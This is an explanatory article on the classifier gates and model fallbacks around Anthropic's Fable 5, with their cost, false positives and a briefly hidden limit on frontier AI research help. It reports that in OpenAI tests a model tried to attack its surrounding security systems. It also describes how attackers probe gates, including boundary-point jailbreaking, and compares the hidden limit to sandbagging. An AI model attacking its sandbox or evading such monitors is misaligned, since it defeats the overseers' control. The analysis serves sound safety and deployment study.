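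Training a probe to work during an answer is difficult because each training example has a single label, harmful or harmless, for a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. Two exchanges might begin with the same innocent chemistry question, and only one go on to discuss a nerve agent. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50 per cent on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to the points in an exchange where the probe's score was highest. The probe could then score the opening as harmless without a penalty, but it was penalised heavily for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange. In training they also averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one alarming word would be less likely to trigger the gate. Averaging doesn't help when the rules themselves cover the user's subject, as Fable 5's did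 for biology at launch.

Anthropic argues that an attacker can word a prompt to trick the model into a harmful answer but will find it much harder to manipulate the model's activations. On about 7,000 attempts to get weapons information, the probe and a separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, and combining them let through fewer attacks than using either alone. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A probe also works on the activations of a particular model, so a developer would presumably have to train a new one for each release.

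OpenAI added activation classifiers for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6 and has kept building on them for Astra. Its announcement doesn't explain their design or report their error rates separately.

Wybitul proposes building the detector into the model during training. A small module inside the model would learn only from examples in a restricted field, such as advanced virology. The model would have to activate the module to use that knowledge, and the activation would flag the request. Separate classifiers have to be small to be fast, so they may miss something that the larger model can detect, and a built-in detector could solve that problem. Researchers have tried the underlying training method in smaller models, but Wybitul acknowledges that no one has shown that it works in large ones with this design.

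### A cheap check before a costly one

Scoring every word of every conversation with a capable classifier takes a lot of computing power. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of Anthropic's filter reduced the success rate of attacks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. But it increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent and raised the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The exchange classifier was harder to get around but used 50 per cent more computing power than the pair of classifiers it replaced.

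A two-stage design saves compute by running the larger classifier only on doubtful cases. Cunningham and colleagues first tried a small classifier in front of one about three times its size. The small one passed on about 10 per cent of traffic. Total compute fell to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier used, partly because they also used newer models and more efficient software. The small classifier accounted for about 77 per cent of the remaining compute because it had to score all the traffic. Replacing it with a probe removed most of that compute.

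The final system ran on Sonnet 4.5's real traffic for a month from 1 December 2025 as a shadow deployment, scoring live requests alongside the existing safeguards. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the larger classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries. Out of a million requests, the larger classifier would examine about 55,000 and the gate would stop about 500.

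The table compares four designs using results from Cunningham and colleagues. A "serious hole" is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

| Design | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Serious holes per 100,000 attack attempts | Real queries stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
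| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in cost is the clearest result. Anthropic says the final system costs about 1 per cent as much to run as Claude Opus 4. The evidence on security is weaker because the figures in the third column are based on 13, 2, 5 and 1 serious vulnerabilities respectively, and the designs did not all guard the same model.

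The effect on ordinary users is also smaller than Anthropic's announcement implies. The announcement compares the 0.05 per cent with the first version's 0.38 per cent, a fall of 87 per cent. But the table shows that the later separate classifiers tested by Cunningham and colleagues had already cut the rate to 0.073 per cent, so most of the improvement seems to have come before the two-stage design. Adding the probe slightly increased the number of queries stopped. The announcement also calls the 0.05 per cent a refusal rate on harmless queries, while the paper presents it as the share of all queries, some of which may have been harmful.

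None of these rates carries over to Fable 5, because its gates cover much more ground.

OpenAI also uses two stages for biology. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of the first as a fast classifier that determines whether the content is related to biology. A student's homework question about cells would therefore go on to OpenAI's second check. The same question should usually stay below Anthropic's first threshold, because Anthropic trained its probe to detect harmful exchanges.

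### The gate that fired on "hello"

On 9 June 2026, the day Fable 5 came out, Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, filed a bug report about it. Claburn (2026) quoted the report the next day in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Famulare wrote that in Claude Code, the model switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every session on his account, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". He added that the model had not read any files, used any tools or received any content from his code repository when the gate fired.

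*Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a blog post from Hyrax, a company that sells automated code review, gives more of Famulare's reasoning. The gate fired on "hello" in six sessions in a row. Famulare concluded that the classifier was scoring the material that Claude Code sends with every message: the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the names of his MCP servers, which are programs that Claude Code connects to through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. One server was named IHME_Global_Burden_of_Disease_Historic_Projections, which a classifier trained to catch almost any biology could easily score as biology.

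His explanation fits what Anthropic has published. Claude Code sends tool definitions with even the shortest message, the checks cover what the model reads, and the biology gate was at its broadest that week. Other causes are possible. MCP Directory's *Fable 5 in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic's documentation warned of fallbacks on the first request of a session and attributed them to the project notes, folder names and the code repository's status. A disease researcher's folders may well have names that suggest biology. The problem affected nearly every session on one account, so a signal attached to the account could conceivably be the cause too.

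A simple experiment could separate these explanations. Claude Code has a safe mode that turns off project notes, MCP servers and some other additions together. If "hello" passed in safe mode, the cause would be something in the user's own setup. Renaming the disease server, and nothing else, would then show whether its name was the cause. Neither Claburn nor Hyrax describes such a test, so Famulare's diagnosis is plausible but unconfirmed.

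Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the bug report, but it did comment on false positives in general that week. A spokesperson told Fortune that users might see more of them while the company refined its classifiers. In a post for developers, Anthropic said it was adjusting the biology and cyber classifiers to fire less often on harmless requests, and it asked users to report mistakes from within Claude Code. Anthropic didn't say in either statement whether the names of connected servers count towards the score.

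If Famulare was right, connecting a system can trigger a gate that Anthropic never designed to react to access. Judging by its name, the server offered historical projections about disease, which are of little use to an attacker. On his account, the gate reacted to words that the connection added to the request. If he had renamed the server "Projections", the model would have had the same access, but the gate might not have triggered. A connector named "Ledger" with permission to move a company's money would add nothing that a biology or cyber classifier should flag.

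### Subject, connection and action

A gate that reacted to access itself would instead have to check which systems the model can reach and what each one permits. It would ignore the name of Famulare's server and could let his "hello" through because the server only supplied data. For the retailer, it could distinguish a read-only database account from one that can change records. It would also trigger before the model did anything, since the permissions exist from the start of the session.

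A gate can also check the action the model is about to take. Suppose the engineer asks the assistant to delete some test orders, and the assistant prepares a command that would delete the real ones. The subject is still online shopping and the connection is the one the engineer uses every day, so only the command shows the danger. A gate that checked each command before it ran could block this one without affecting the rest of the session.

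The simplest gate uses a fixed list. Anthropic's *Model configuration*, part of the Claude Code documentation, includes an example settings file that allows one named command, which checks the code's style. A fixed list suits routine work better than open-ended work, where nobody can specify every acceptable command in advance.

OpenAI has a more flexible check on Astra, a set of classifiers that examines the model's written reasoning and actions and automatically stops activity that may be unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, the user may then have to review the action before the task continues. In the API, the task stops. Of the deployed checks, this monitor comes closest to a gate that examines the attempted action, though it isn't a downgrade because it doesn't hand the work to a weaker model.

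OpenAI's tests show why a gate might need to check the model's actions. In simulated hacking exercises, the model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to reach those systems in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. A gate that checked only the user's words or the connected tools could not have detected these attempts, because it would have had the same information whether or not the model strayed from its task.

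Checks on actions also make errors. OpenAI warns that the safeguards on Astra may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. Action checks can also miss a harmful plan whose steps each look harmless, such as copying a table, compressing the copy and uploading it. A check that looked only at commands would miss an exploit that the model wrote out for the engineer. On Astra, OpenAI runs classifiers for cyber misuse alongside the monitor for unauthorised actions.

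## What happens when a request is handed to a weaker model

The effect of switching to a weaker model depends on how long that model stays in place and what it takes over from the stronger one. The switch may hardly affect the answer to a single question, but it can matter a great deal when an assistant is halfway through changing a database.

### The switch in Anthropic's apps

Suppose the retailer's engineer is using Claude Opus 5.5 in the Claude app and asks for the exploit. If the cyber classifier flags the request, the app runs it again on Opus 4.8, shows a notice and, according to Anthropic, labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The model picker then stays on Opus 4.8. The engineer can switch back to Opus 5.5 at any time but may set off the same gate again.

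Claude Code also has a fallback for overloaded models, which lasts for only one turn (a user's message and the work that follows it). It makes sense for the safety fallback to last longer, because flagged text stays in the conversation, while an overloaded server may recover within a minute. But one flagged file early in a session can leave the engineer on the weaker model for hours of unrelated work.

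In some subjects, the user has no further fallback after the switch. In biology, for example, the first flagged request on Opus 5.5 moves the session to Opus 5, where any later request that the biology classifiers flag is refused.

Claude Code also carries over the effort level, which sets how much reasoning the model does. Opus 5.5 normally runs at medium effort and Opus 4.8 at high, but after a switch from Opus 5.5, Opus 4.8 runs at medium. The engineer gets an older model working below its usual effort unless they notice and raise the setting.

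Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can either edit the request and try again or send it to the weaker model. Claude Code calls this setting "Ask each time". In an automated run that can't show these choices, the turn ends with a refusal.

The option also works differently for subagents, which the main model starts to handle parts of a job. A flagged subagent fails without prompting the user, and the main model receives the error and decides what to do about the unfinished task, even though the setting is meant to involve a person. With automatic switching on, only the subagent moves to the weaker model, so two models of different strength may work on the same job.

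### The switch in the programming interface

The server answers a flagged API request with HTTP status 200, the standard web code for success, and gives "refusal" as the reason the model stopped. If the gate fired before the model wrote anything, the answer is empty. Anthropic warns developers that they will miss these refusals if they monitor only error codes. The retailer's dashboard could show a healthy service while its assistant was returning blank answers.

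API customers have to set up the retry themselves, either on Anthropic's server or in their own software. With server-side fallback, they add a setting to the request, and Anthropic's server tries another model within the same call. They can let Anthropic pick the model based on the subject of the flag, or name up to three models for the server to try in order. With client-side fallback, the customer's software detects the refusal and sends the request to another model. Developers can use a component supplied by Anthropic for this or write their own.

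According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, developers can use only certain models for server-side fallback. Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 can fall back to Opus 5 or Opus 4.8, Opus 5 only to Opus 4.8, and Sonnet 5.5 only to Sonnet 5. If the retailer listed Opus 5 first and Opus 4.8 second, a flagged cyber request would go to Opus 5, and then to Opus 4.8 if Opus 5's own gate stopped it.

Only a classifier's decision triggers this kind of fallback. When the model itself declines because of its training, it returns what Anthropic describes as a standard text response, which software would treat like any other answer. If the fallback model is overloaded, the server returns the original refusal with a suggested model to try directly. A burst of flagged requests could therefore leave some users without an answer even if the developer set up the fallback correctly.

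The setting applies to only one request at a time. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn that retry buttons and the steps that follow a tool's result often build their own requests and can omit the setting. A long job may involve hundreds of requests, and any one that lacks the setting could end in a refusal.

After a server-side switch, Anthropic's server sends later requests in that conversation straight to the model that took over, for about an hour. This avoids paying for another attempt that would probably fail. But Anthropic doesn't guarantee this routing, and it tells developers that the server may try the original model again at any time. A job lasting several hours could move back and forth between the two models.

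#### When the gate fires mid-answer

Many assistants stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it. If the gate fires partway through a streamed answer, server-side fallback keeps the text already on the screen, adds a marker, and has the weaker model continue from there. The weaker model receives only that text, not the stronger model's reasoning or any command it was in the middle of writing. Bricken and colleagues point out that software can't read a half-written command anyway and should drop it.

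Without streaming, the server throws away the partial answer and the weaker model starts again from the original request.

### Who pays for a flagged request

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that the gate stopped before the model had written anything. By September it was charging for such refusals in three categories: biology, frontier AI research, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. An attacker may send thousands of versions of a prompt in search of one that gets through, and pays nothing for the failed attempts if refusals are free.

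The charge is a weak deterrent against short prompts. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens, so 10,000 attempts of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $100. By contrast, a legitimate user with 100,000 tokens of files and history in the conversation could pay about $1 for a single false alarm, a hundred times as much as the attacker pays per attempt. (Anthropic charges less for text it has recently processed and stored.)

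Anthropic says it chose these categories because they have the fewest false positives, but its help pages refer to the lowest rates and its developer guide refers to low volumes. The volume could be low because few customers work in biology, even if those who do run into the gate often. Early refusals in cybersecurity remain free, so security teams don't pay for them, but attackers can also test that gate at no charge.

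In every category, if the gate fires mid-answer, Anthropic charges for the input and for whatever the model had already written. It also charges for the weaker model's answer, at that model's price.

Switching models would also be expensive without a discount that Anthropic calls fallback credit. Anthropic caches the processed beginning of a conversation to avoid reprocessing it each turn, but each model needs its own cache. According to Bricken and colleagues, writing text to the cache in June cost at least 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back cost a tenth of the normal price. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, switching would cost at least as much as 125,000 ordinary input tokens, compared with 10,000 for keeping the same model. The credit reduces the cost of switching to the equivalent of 10,000 tokens.

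Server-side fallback applies the credit automatically. To get it, developers who write their own retry have to send back a token from the refusal within five minutes, with the prompt unchanged. Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, provides the token only if the original request used the cache.

### Halfway through a database migration

The following example is illustrative. The events are invented, but the handover follows Anthropic's documented rules.

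The retailer is migrating its customer records to a new database. Its assistant runs on Opus 5.5 through the API, with streaming and server-side fallback. The plan is to copy the records in 100 batches, connect the shop to the new database, and delete the old one. The engineer has told the assistant not to delete anything until the finance team has checked the totals.

After batch 40, Opus 5.5 opens a file to look up a column name. The file turns out to be an old penetration-test report that contains a working exploit. Opus 5.5 has written "Copying batch 41 now" and begun the command when the cyber classifier fires and Opus 4.8 takes over.

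| Part of the job | Does Opus 4.8 get it? |
|---|---|
| The engineer's instructions | Yes |
| The results of batches 1 to 40 | Yes, if the software still includes them in the conversation |
| The plan, as far as Opus 5.5 wrote it out | Yes |
| Opus 5.5's reasoning | No |
| The sentence "Copying batch 41 now" | Yes |
| The half-written command to copy batch 41 | No |
| The report with the exploit | Yes |
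| The connection to both databases | Yes, with the same permissions |

The retailer's software would normally hold the login details for the databases and carry out commands for whichever model is running. After the switch, Opus 4.8 can therefore delete the old database, just as Opus 5.5 could.

Opus 4.8 could easily misread the sentence about batch 41. It has the announcement but not the command, so it might treat the batch as done and go on to batch 42. About one per cent of the customers would then be missing from the new database. Comparing the number of records in the two databases would reveal the gap, but only if the model or a person runs that check.

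The missing reasoning could cause a less obvious mistake. Suppose Opus 5.5 found duplicate accounts in batch 12 and planned to merge them at the end, but never wrote this down in the conversation. Opus 4.8 has the results of batch 12 and might spot the duplicates itself, but it has no record of the plan to merge them.

A badly built retry could also repeat work. Some tools run on Anthropic's servers as part of a single request, and Anthropic warns that a retry without the credit token can run and bill for them again. Repeating a web search only wastes money, but if the tool had added customer records, a second run might duplicate them.

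#### Stop, switch or ask

If the system stops at batch 40, the shop keeps running on the old database and no records are lost, but the copied records slowly go out of date as customers place orders and change their addresses. If the retailer had connected the shop to the new database before copying the records, the same stop could have locked out more than half of its customers.

If the system switches to Opus 4.8, the migration may well finish on time. Anthropic expects its Opus models to answer most legitimate requests that the gates on Fable 5 stop helpfully, and copying batches is routine work. But Opus 4.8 would also read the report containing the exploit, and its own safeguards might stop the job anyway. The worst outcome would be if Opus 4.8 skipped batch 41 and then deleted the old database. The finance team's check should prevent this if Opus 4.8 follows the instruction to wait for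 it.

If the system asks a person, the engineer can see that the report has nothing to do with the migration. They could count the records, start a new conversation without the report, and continue on Opus 5.5 from batch 41. This is also a handover, because the new conversation contains only what the engineer puts into it, but the engineer has checked the facts first. It might take ten minutes during working hours, but at three in the morning the migration would effectively stop until someone answered.

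### Has anyone measured a mid-task switch?

The rules make the mistakes in the example possible, but no published test appears to measure how well a weaker model finishes a job that a stronger one began, so nobody knows how common those mistakes are.

Tools for such a test exist. The UK AI Security Institute's testing software, Inspect, records which model served each request and counts the fallbacks in each task, according to its guide *Fallbacks*. It can also mark a refused task as an error. Otherwise the task typically scores zero, and the tester can't tell it from one that the model failed.

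Anthropic's own results are only weak evidence of how a switch to a weaker model affects the work. *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a score of 74.6 per cent on a set of scientific research tasks with the safeguards on. Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, scored 75.3 per cent. The safeguards seem to have lowered the average score only slightly, but Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks in which the model switched. If there were very few, switching could have caused all of them to fail without changing the average much.

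A better test would switch to the weaker model at a random point in each task, without waiting for a flag. It would compare the results with those from the stronger model alone and the weaker model alone on the same tasks. If the runs with a switch did worse than the weaker model alone, the handover itself would be causing harm.

### What an operator should record and decide

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* describes the safeguards as a control that customers depend on but don't operate. The retailer can't adjust Anthropic's classifier, but it can decide in advance what its own software does when a request is flagged.

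The software should record each refusal and each answer from a fallback model as separate events. Anthropic recommends an alert when the two counts diverge, because the difference is the number of flagged requests that went unanswered. For a migration, the log should also include the subject of the flag, the last completed step and the model that wrote each command.

A log based on the model that the retailer requested would record Opus 4.8's work as Opus 5.5's. Checking only for the marker that shows a switch isn't enough either, because the marker is missing from later turns that the server sends straight to the weaker model. The usage record that comes with each response covers both cases.

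The retailer also has to decide which model may take over. It can let Anthropic choose, which saves maintenance work, but Anthropic's recommendation may change. If the retailer names a model itself, it can first test that model on a copy of the database.

Automatic switching should be off for work that nobody can undo, at least until someone has measured how well these handovers go. In the API, this means leaving out the fallback setting and making sure no other part of the software retries on a weaker model. In Claude Code, a company can leave the fallback model off its list of allowed models, so a flagged request ends in a refusal. Automatic switching is reasonable for work that only reads data, such as the search for missing orders, because a poor answer does little harm and the engineer can ask again.

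The retailer's own software carries out the commands, so it could let Opus 4.8 continue but hold any command that changes or deletes records until the engineer approves it. To detect a switch partway through a streamed answer, the software would have to check the marker as well as the model named at the start, which would still be the original model. The retailer could also run the whole migration on Opus 4.8, which would avoid the handover, though Opus 4.8's own safeguards could still interrupt the job.

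Turning off switching makes interruptions more likely, so the job has to be able to resume after them. After each batch, the assistant could record in a file what it has copied, checked and postponed. The person or model that takes over could then find the plan for the duplicates in batch 12 and see that batch 41 was never copied.

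## The restriction on frontier AI research

The retailer can log a downgrade only if Anthropic reports it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it told users about downgrades on cybersecurity, biology and distillation. It also weakened the model's help with some frontier AI research without telling the users affected. Within days it stopped hiding this restriction but left it in place.

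### The hidden limit at launch

Anthropic disclosed that the limit existed, but few customers would have seen the passage, which was on page 13 of the model's system card, a 319-page document about its safety tests. In the launch announcement, Anthropic listed only cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation as the areas its classifiers covered, and promised to tell users about every fallback. A customer who read only the announcement would have had no reason to expect weaker help with AI research.

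Anthropic replaced the passage on 11 June, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay from the day after the launch, reproduces the original. The limit applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM [large language model] development". Anthropic's three examples were pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and the design of machine-learning chips. A pretraining pipeline prepares huge amounts of text and feeds them to a new model in the first stage of training.

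Fable 5 still answered the flagged requests, but Anthropic made it less effective at them. The card listed three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction that the user can't see. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the system adds to the model's activations as it works, to shift its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains only a small set of weights, so it takes little compute to produce a variant that is worse at one kind of work.

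Anthropic didn't say which of these methods it was using or how much worse the answers became. It didn't describe planting errors on purpose, and it expected the model to behave normally in other respects. But a user who receives a slow or faulty training script can't tell whether the cause was sabotage, a milder limit on the model's abilities or an ordinary mistake.

Anthropic forecast that the limit would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) copied these figures from the card on 10 June. The revised passage contains no equivalent forecast.

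An average over all traffic is a poor measure of the limit's effect on the organisations concerned. If 0.1 per cent of organisations used Claude as much as the average customer, they would account for 0.1 per cent of traffic. A limit affecting 0.03 per cent of all traffic, all of it from those organisations, would affect almost a third of their requests. AI developers probably use Claude more than most customers, which would lower that share, but the limit could still have affected a substantial part of their work.

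It also seems hard to weaken a model in one field without side effects. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that early prototypes of the limit caused repeated reasoning failures. These failures led to what looked like distress in the model, so Anthropic tracked signs of distress from then on and found no increase in the version it launched. Anthropic doesn't say whether the reasoning failures had stopped.

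### The reversal

The passage drew immediate anger. Understanding AI quoted the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called it "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and found it "shockingly hostile". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters on cybersecurity and biology, however frustrating, but called the AI-research limit the damaging part of the release.

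Anthropic announced the change on 10 June, the day after the launch. A spokesperson said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 from that week and that API customers would receive a reason for each refusal (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). The company said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

Anthropic added a notice and also moved the work from the weakened Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, an older model that was working normally and whose abilities users could look up or test for themselves. It could have kept the weakened model and only told users when it was running.

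In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether, which it has not done.

### Why a hidden limit can be narrower

Anthropic explained why it had originally hidden the safeguard in a post for developers, which Willison reproduced. It said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. Anthropic could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives.

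Suppose an engineer at a rival AI company wants help with a system for training a large model. If a notice appears whenever the gate is triggered, the engineer can reword the request until the notices stop. A small change may be enough if the classifier flags only requests very close to the forbidden task. The developer therefore has to flag a wider range of requests, including harmless ones such as a student's question about splitting a small model between two machines. Without a notice, the engineer doesn't know which wording worked, so the developer can keep the range narrow.

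Software can do the same probing much faster. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* gives the example of boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK AI Security Institute that repeatedly adjusts prompts based on whether a classifier flags them. The institute used it to find prompts that reliably got past Anthropic's classifiers. Such a method needs a clear yes or no for each prompt, which it can get from a visible gate but not from slightly worse code.

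The visible version of the gate caught some harmless work. One reader who commented on the essay had been downgraded to Opus 4.8 while checking possible mathematical errors in a published machine-learning paper. The reader thought the answer was good and said they wouldn't have spotted the switch without the notice. Anthropic's revised card gives no false-positive rate for the new gate, so outsiders can't tell how much wider it was than the hidden one.

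The drawback of a visible gate may be largely temporary. By September, Anthropic counted AI research among the categories with the fewest false positives. If the gate did become precise within three months, the main benefit of secrecy was an earlier release.

Secrecy also works only while the people it targets can't measure the quality of the answers. Another commenter argued that a Chinese team would study the pattern for a few hours and then treat a weakened answer as a refusal. Someone else replied that a team that had never seen the model at full strength might struggle to tell the difference. But a well-funded team could give the same tasks to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 many times. If the newer model did worse on just one kind of work, the team would have good reason to suspect a limit. A graduate student with a small budget couldn't run that comparison, so the secrecy would probably have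 worked best against the people Anthropic was least worried about.

The essay also asked why Anthropic hadn't hidden its gates on cybersecurity and biology, where misuse seems more dangerous and secrecy would also make the gates harder to probe. The most likely answer is that Anthropic had a head start there, since it built Fable 5's announced classifiers on earlier ones. That fits Anthropic's own explanation, but it also means that the company was willing to run visible gates against highly motivated attackers once it had made them robust.

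### What secrecy does to research and trust

A hidden limit can corrupt a research result without the researcher noticing. Suppose a researcher asks Fable 5 to write code for two training methods in order to compare them, and the classifier flags only the first. The model might write worse code for that method, which would make the second appear better, and the researcher could publish a false finding. A visible fallback could spoil the same experiment, but the researcher would know which code to rewrite. Hidden limits also make the model itself harder to evaluate, because an evaluator can count visible fallbacks but not hidden limits.

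The doubt spread well beyond the requests that Anthropic meant to affect. Almost none of the essayist's friends in safety research could tell whether their projects would trigger the limit, so they were very reluctant to use Fable 5. Much of their work, such as training models to behave safely or studying how they compute their answers, uses the same techniques as frontier development. The limit, which Anthropic introduced for safety, could therefore have slowed safety research. However, the evidence is one person's conversations over a single day, and the reversal came too soon for anyone to measure a loss.

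Users also can't report an error that they can't see. The author credits complaints about earlier classifiers with making them more precise, and feared that a hidden limit would remove both the information and the pressure to improve. Without such complaints, Anthropic would have had only its own checks to confirm that false positives were rare, which weakens its main argument for secrecy. Anthropic could also have widened the limit over time without outsiders noticing, because users who saw the model get worse at some tasks couldn't have told a broader limit from an ordinary decline.

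The author compared the episode to a central fear in AI safety, that a model might pretend to help while deliberately holding back. Researchers call this sandbagging and usually study it as something a model might do against its developer's wishes, whereas here the developer arranged it. The comparison overstates how similar the motives are, but in both cases the user believes the model is doing its best and has no way to check.

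### Anthropic's reasons for the restriction

The main reason the system card gives for the restriction is that Fable 5 might speed up other developers. Anthropic worried that these developers would build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", although it remained uncertain how severe this risk was.

This justifies limiting the model's help, but doesn't by itself justify hiding the limit. A visible switch to Opus 4.8 withholds Fable 5's extra ability just as well unless people can get around the gate, and secrecy helps only by making that harder. Anthropic's worry is also partly about whether the other developer is careful, but as far as Anthropic's documents show, the gate applies the same downgrade regardless of the developer's safeguards.

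Anthropic imposed the restriction even though the model had not crossed its formal threshold for automated research. It judged Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, to be well below the level of its human engineers. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, Anthropic again assessed the risk from automated AI research as low, and tests by METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, were consistent with that. The restriction is compatible with these assessments, since a model can save another developer months of work without replacing its researchers. But the case for the restriction then depends on how much the model would help a less careful developer, and Anthropic has published little evidence about that.

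The second reason is national security. The spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that gets the best performance out of them. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to erode that lead, for example by optimising chips that foreign adversaries have developed. This is the most specific of its reasons, and it probably explains why the current rules mention low-level programs for "certain non-standard chips", but it appears in neither version of the card's passage on AI research.

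The chip argument gives little support for keeping the limit secret. Engineers can easily measure how fast a program runs on a chip, so a team that received poor code from Fable 5 would know it was slow, even if they didn't know why, and could try another model or write the code themselves. Hiding the limit might have delayed that team, but a refusal would have delayed them too.

Anthropic's third reason is that its terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing AI systems, a restriction it calls standard across the industry. According to the system card, enforcing the ban with software avoids helping the people most willing to break it. That makes sense, because a contract does little to stop someone who intends to ignore it. But while a breach of contract is normally a reason to refuse service, it is a poor reason to supply a worse service and let the customer believe nothing has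 changed, especially when the software may have flagged the wrong person.

All three reasons can justify some kind of gate. The case for hiding the gate rests on speed and resistance to probing, and Anthropic gave up both advantages as soon as researchers objected.

### The conflict of interest

Anthropic competes with the developers it restricts, and it uses its models in its own research. The system card includes examples of staff using Mythos 5 internally, including in an investigation into steering a model's behaviour. The company therefore keeps the full benefit of the tool while deciding how much of it rivals may use. It also had a lot of money at stake, having filed confidentially for a stock market listing earlier in June.

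Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research group Fast.ai, proposed reversing the restriction. He argued that if the aim is to slow AI's improvement of itself, the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else has access, so that the frontier stays where it is. This would remove Anthropic's advantage, but the frontier would stay put only until a rival caught up. The rival could then move ahead using Anthropic's model, and it might be one of the less careful developers that Anthropic had in mind.

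*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* focuses more on concerns about power. If models like Fable 5 do speed up AI development, withholding that help makes it harder for other companies, universities and open-source projects to catch up. A small group of people at one company also decided, overnight, to put AI research in the same class as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, calls the secrecy a serious mistake but considers it legitimate for Anthropic to keep others from developing frontier models with Fable 5, even if the motive is partly competitive. Few people expect a company to help its rivals overtake it. But Anthropic presented the restriction as a safeguard, which needs a better justification than the company's own advantage.

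Anthropic's developer guide defines "frontier_llm", its label for frontier AI research, as help with developing competing models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. This definition doesn't mention danger, whereas the guide defines the cybersecurity and biology labels by the harm that a request could enable.

On its help page for the Opus models, Anthropic directs security teams and life scientists to programmes in which vetted organisations can get fewer restrictions, but it lists no such programme for AI researchers. If the only worry were careless developers, one might expect careful ones to have a way to qualify for an exemption. There may be innocent explanations, such as the difficulty of judging another company's safeguards, but the lack of an exemption is what one would expect of a company protecting its lead.

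Outsiders can't tell which motive matters more, because both would produce much the same gate, but they can watch how far it extends. The consumer terms, as the essay quotes them, forbid developing competing products, including training "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". Read broadly, this could cover far more than frontier research, so Anthropic could widen the gate a long way without changing its terms. Users might notice if it did, because fallbacks are now visible.

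### The present rules

Anthropic's examples of what the gate covers on Fable 5 and 5.1 have changed since June. Anthropic still lists distributed training infrastructure and chip design, but it has added kernels for certain non-standard chips and dropped pretraining pipelines. These are only examples, so pretraining pipelines may still trigger the gate. The help page doesn't specify which model now handles AI research requests that trigger the gate.

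When a request to Opus 5.5 is flagged as frontier AI research, Opus 5 answers it instead, and Opus 5 has no gate on such research. A rival can therefore get Opus 5's full help with the same tasks, although the terms still forbid using it to build a competing model. Because the gate withholds only Opus 5.5's improvements over Opus 5, it can delay a competitor but is unlikely to stop one.

Anthropic says that most AI and machine-learning work is unaffected. The table entries are interpretations of how the published wording for Fable 5.1 applies to some typical tasks, not test results.

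| Task | Likely treatment on Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|
| Forecasting the retailer's sales from past orders | Unaffected |
| Adapting a small language model to answer customers' questions, on one machine | Unaffected |
| Checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper | Should be unaffected, but a reader reported a downgrade in June |
| Writing a kernel for a widely used graphics chip | Probably unaffected |
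| Splitting a university's mid-sized model across several machines | Unclear |
| Building a system to train a frontier model on thousands of chips | Fallback |
| Designing a new chip for machine learning | Fallback |

It's unclear whether the restriction covers the university's project, because Anthropic hasn't published a limit on model size or number of machines. The code for training on eight chips can look much like the code for training on eight thousand, so a classifier that reads only the code may be unable to distinguish them. Anthropic also doesn't say which chips it considers non-standard. It acknowledges in the developer guide that harmless machine-learning work can set off the gate.

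According to a copy of the June post for developers, users who think a flag is mistaken can report it through a feedback command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down button on fallbacks in the Claude app, or an appeal form for API requests. Users would not have known when to use these options under the hidden limit.

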